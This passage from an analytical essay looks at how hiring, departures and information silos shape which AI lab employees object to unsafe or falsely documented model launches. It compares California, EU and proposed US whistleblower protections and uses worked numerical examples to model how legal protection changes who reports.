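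The isolation of dissenters also matters. If a lab replaces anyone who refuses a task, and the replacement does it, each employee may conclude that refusing is pointless. Employees could stop the lab by refusing together, but none can be sure the others will join in. Kovarik points out that even a lone refusal has some effect, since it causes delay and the replacement is probably less skilled. An engineer with strong safety convictions who cares only about results may give in once she expects the launch to go ahead anyway, whereas an honest engineer who won't sign a false statement doesn't need to believe that her refusal will stop the launch.

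A third factor is the company's control of information. If recognising a danger requires combining three facts, and three teams that rarely talk to each other each know only one, neither honesty nor conviction will lead anyone to object.

All of this can happen without anyone planning it, because companies compete and those whose habits happen to protect profits tend to survive. Kovarik presents the list as proof that such a company is possible, but doesn't claim to know which of these things happen at real labs or how much they matter.

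### What an OpenAI employee thinks happens

In a comment on Kovarik's essay, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao called selective hiring "very real" but argued that much of the selection comes from worried people's own choices. According to leogao, many who fear an AI catastrophe refuse to join OpenAI, and those who join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Others leave because they feel sidelined. Projects that prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product, or make models more capable, get support more easily than research on more distant dangers.

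Leogao thought secrecy between teams explained little, because teams in a large company fail to talk to each other anyway, and getting them to talk often isn't enough to change what they do. Leogao also thought OpenAI rarely fired anyone for worrying about catastrophe, and that only Aschenbrenner's dismissal could arguably count. Leogao gave this view before the three disputed dismissals of October 2026.

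Leogao says the reply is one person's guess about one company, but it is still some of the best evidence available because few current employees publicly explain why their colleagues leave. Leogao also guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI staff did not take extinction risk seriously. Opinion may have shifted since then, given how many of them signed the July 2026 letter, though signing took little effort.

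Another commenter objected that if worried people stay away and those inside feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out. This matters more for deciding how much to blame OpenAI than for working out who remains to object.

### Who is left

Growth can change a workforce even faster than departures. Leogao says OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year. Suppose a lab starts with 100 staff, half of them convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, and doubles every year for three years. If only one new hire in ten is convinced and nobody leaves, the convinced share falls from 50 to 15 percent. If 20 percent of the convinced staff and 10 percent of the others also leave each year, and the lab replaces them from the same pool, the share falls only slightly further, to 12 percent.

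When convinced people leave, those who stay also lose allies who could help them hold out against a majority. If the lab assigns people to teams at random, the departures cut the chance that at least one of an engineer's five closest colleagues shares her conviction from 97 to 47 percent. In practice, worried people tend to gather on the same teams, so a safety researcher may have plenty of allies while an engineer on a product team has none.

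Sorting probably affects honesty less, since a person doesn't need an opinion about AI to be honest, and honest people have no obvious reason to avoid a lab they regard as an ordinary employer. But candid people, who say unwelcome things aloud, may leave faster than honest people who keep their doubts to themselves. Suppose that each year a lab loses 20 percent of its convinced staff, 15 percent of its candid staff and 10 percent of everyone else. After five years, 33 percent of the convinced staff, 44 percent of the candid staff and 59 percent of the others remain. The people left might refuse to sign a false document but see nothing wrong with launching a half-tested model.

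At a lab with a safety mission, the order could be reversed. People with strong safety convictions want to work there and feel at home, while a candid employee who keeps saying that the lab exaggerates its safety may become unpopular. The lab could end up with many people who fear AI and few who will criticise their employer. Nobody has published departure rates by trait for any lab, so both patterns are guesses.

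Sorting also makes research harder. A survey of current staff misses everyone who left because of what they believed, and hiring people with similar beliefs narrows the range of conviction within a lab.

### Which disclosures the law protects

People have less reason to leave if they can object safely. Several laws are meant to make this possible, but they differ on whether a danger must be illegal before an employee can report it. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the people behind the "Right to Warn" letter, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

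| Protection | Who it covers | What they can report | Must it be illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Violations of law, including the state's AI act, SB 53 | Yes |
| SB 53's own protection | Employees responsible for the most serious AI risks | Violations of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | No |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Generally |
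| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers to public safety, health or national security | No |
| Labs' own policies | Whoever the lab chooses | Whatever the lab chooses | Depends on the lab |

The false launch document could violate California's SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act therefore protects any employee of a large developer, including an accountant, who reports such a false statement to the government. It also protects employees who report that a large developer has broken its own published safety framework.

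The rule for lawful dangers is much narrower. *Labor Code section 1107*, as printed by Public.Law, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack that a person directs would not count, however much damage it did. The act is also unclear about which employees it covers. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could include most information-security staff, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes.

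California law therefore gives wider protection to someone who says "this document is false" than to someone who says "this model is dangerous". The first complaint needs only honesty and some knowledge of the facts, but people with safety conviction most want to make the second.

If a covered employee sues, she first has to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report, according to the act on FindLaw. Sayidali and colleagues regard the difficulty of proving retaliation as a major obstacle, and this rule reduces it. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a lawsuit is the more serious threat to a company.

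The act also has gaps. Contractors, who often test models for labs, have no protection unless a court treats them as employees. Companies may try to find out who used the anonymous channel. It is unclear what the attorney general could do about a reported danger that breaks no law. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI, using public information about computing power and revenue, could identify only OpenAI as a large developer under the act.

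The European rules cover more people than SB 53, including relatives who might face retaliation over a report. They have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Unlike SB 53, they explicitly protect people who go public, though only in limited circumstances, such as when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. They generally don't cover dangers that break no rule, but the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. The rules are most useful to staff who work in Europe, but many lab employees work in California.

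Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the US AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but it was still a proposal in August 2026. Existing federal law protects some reports of deception. For example, a false claim about testing that misleads investors could be securities fraud. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says that people whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. But the Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, a steep fall, and its current leadership had brought just one AI-related fraud case by March 2026.

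Labs can promise whistleblowers more protection than the law requires. The Information reports that OpenAI recently updated its whistleblower policy, after similar steps by Anthropic. It also reports that both companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. A company policy can protect someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law or reports a broken internal rule, but the company usually interprets the policy and decides whether to change it. An employee who distrusts her managers has little reason to rely on the policy unless a court would enforce it.

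### The same engineer with and without protection

Whistleblower protection could change which trait matters. Suppose the engineer has $2 million in unvested stock and her manager has refused to correct the launch document. She thinks that reporting the problem without a protected channel carries a 20 percent chance of losing her job and the stock, an expected loss of $400,000 in stock. An anonymous channel and a law that protects her would lower her estimate to 2 percent and the expected loss to $40,000.

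Suppose also that she will accept an expected loss of up to $100,000 to get the false passage corrected if she is honest but unworried about AI, and up to $500,000 if she has a strong safety conviction. Without the channel, she reports only if she has that conviction, whereas with the channel she also reports if she is honest but unworried.

Suppose 1,000 employees are in her position. Fifty have both traits, 50 have only conviction, 300 have only integrity, and 600 have neither and never report.

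| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who report | 100 | 400 |
| Share of them who are convinced | 100% | 25% |
| Correlation of reporting with conviction | 1.00 | .41 |
| Correlation of reporting with integrity | .10 | .90 |

Real people are far less predictable, so the actual correlations would be much smaller. But the example suggests the hypothesis that only the most convinced staff speak up when protection is weak, while ordinary honest staff join them when it is good. If so, conviction could look like the better predictor at one lab and integrity at another, even if their staff had the same mix of traits.

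This hypothesis depends on conviction making people accept larger losses than honesty does, which nobody has tested at a lab. If honest people would give up more, the result would be reversed. Protection may also matter less than the hypothesis implies. In the federal survey that Dungan and colleagues analysed, employees who feared reprisal had reported wrongdoing about as often as anyone else. And a reporting channel does little for people who haven't heard of it or don't believe it is anonymous.

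Financial rewards could make both traits worse predictors of who reports fraud. If a regulator collected $50 million from a lab, the person who reported the fraud might receive $5 million to $15 million, more than the engineer's stock is worth. Some of the 600 employees with neither trait might then report too.

Comparing contractors with employees is one way to test the hypothesis, because some contractors do the same safety testing without the same legal protection in California. If the hypothesis is right, strong safety convictions should be more common among contractors who report problems than among employees who do. A researcher would have to account for differences in pay and job security, since contractors usually have less stock to lose but are easier to replace.
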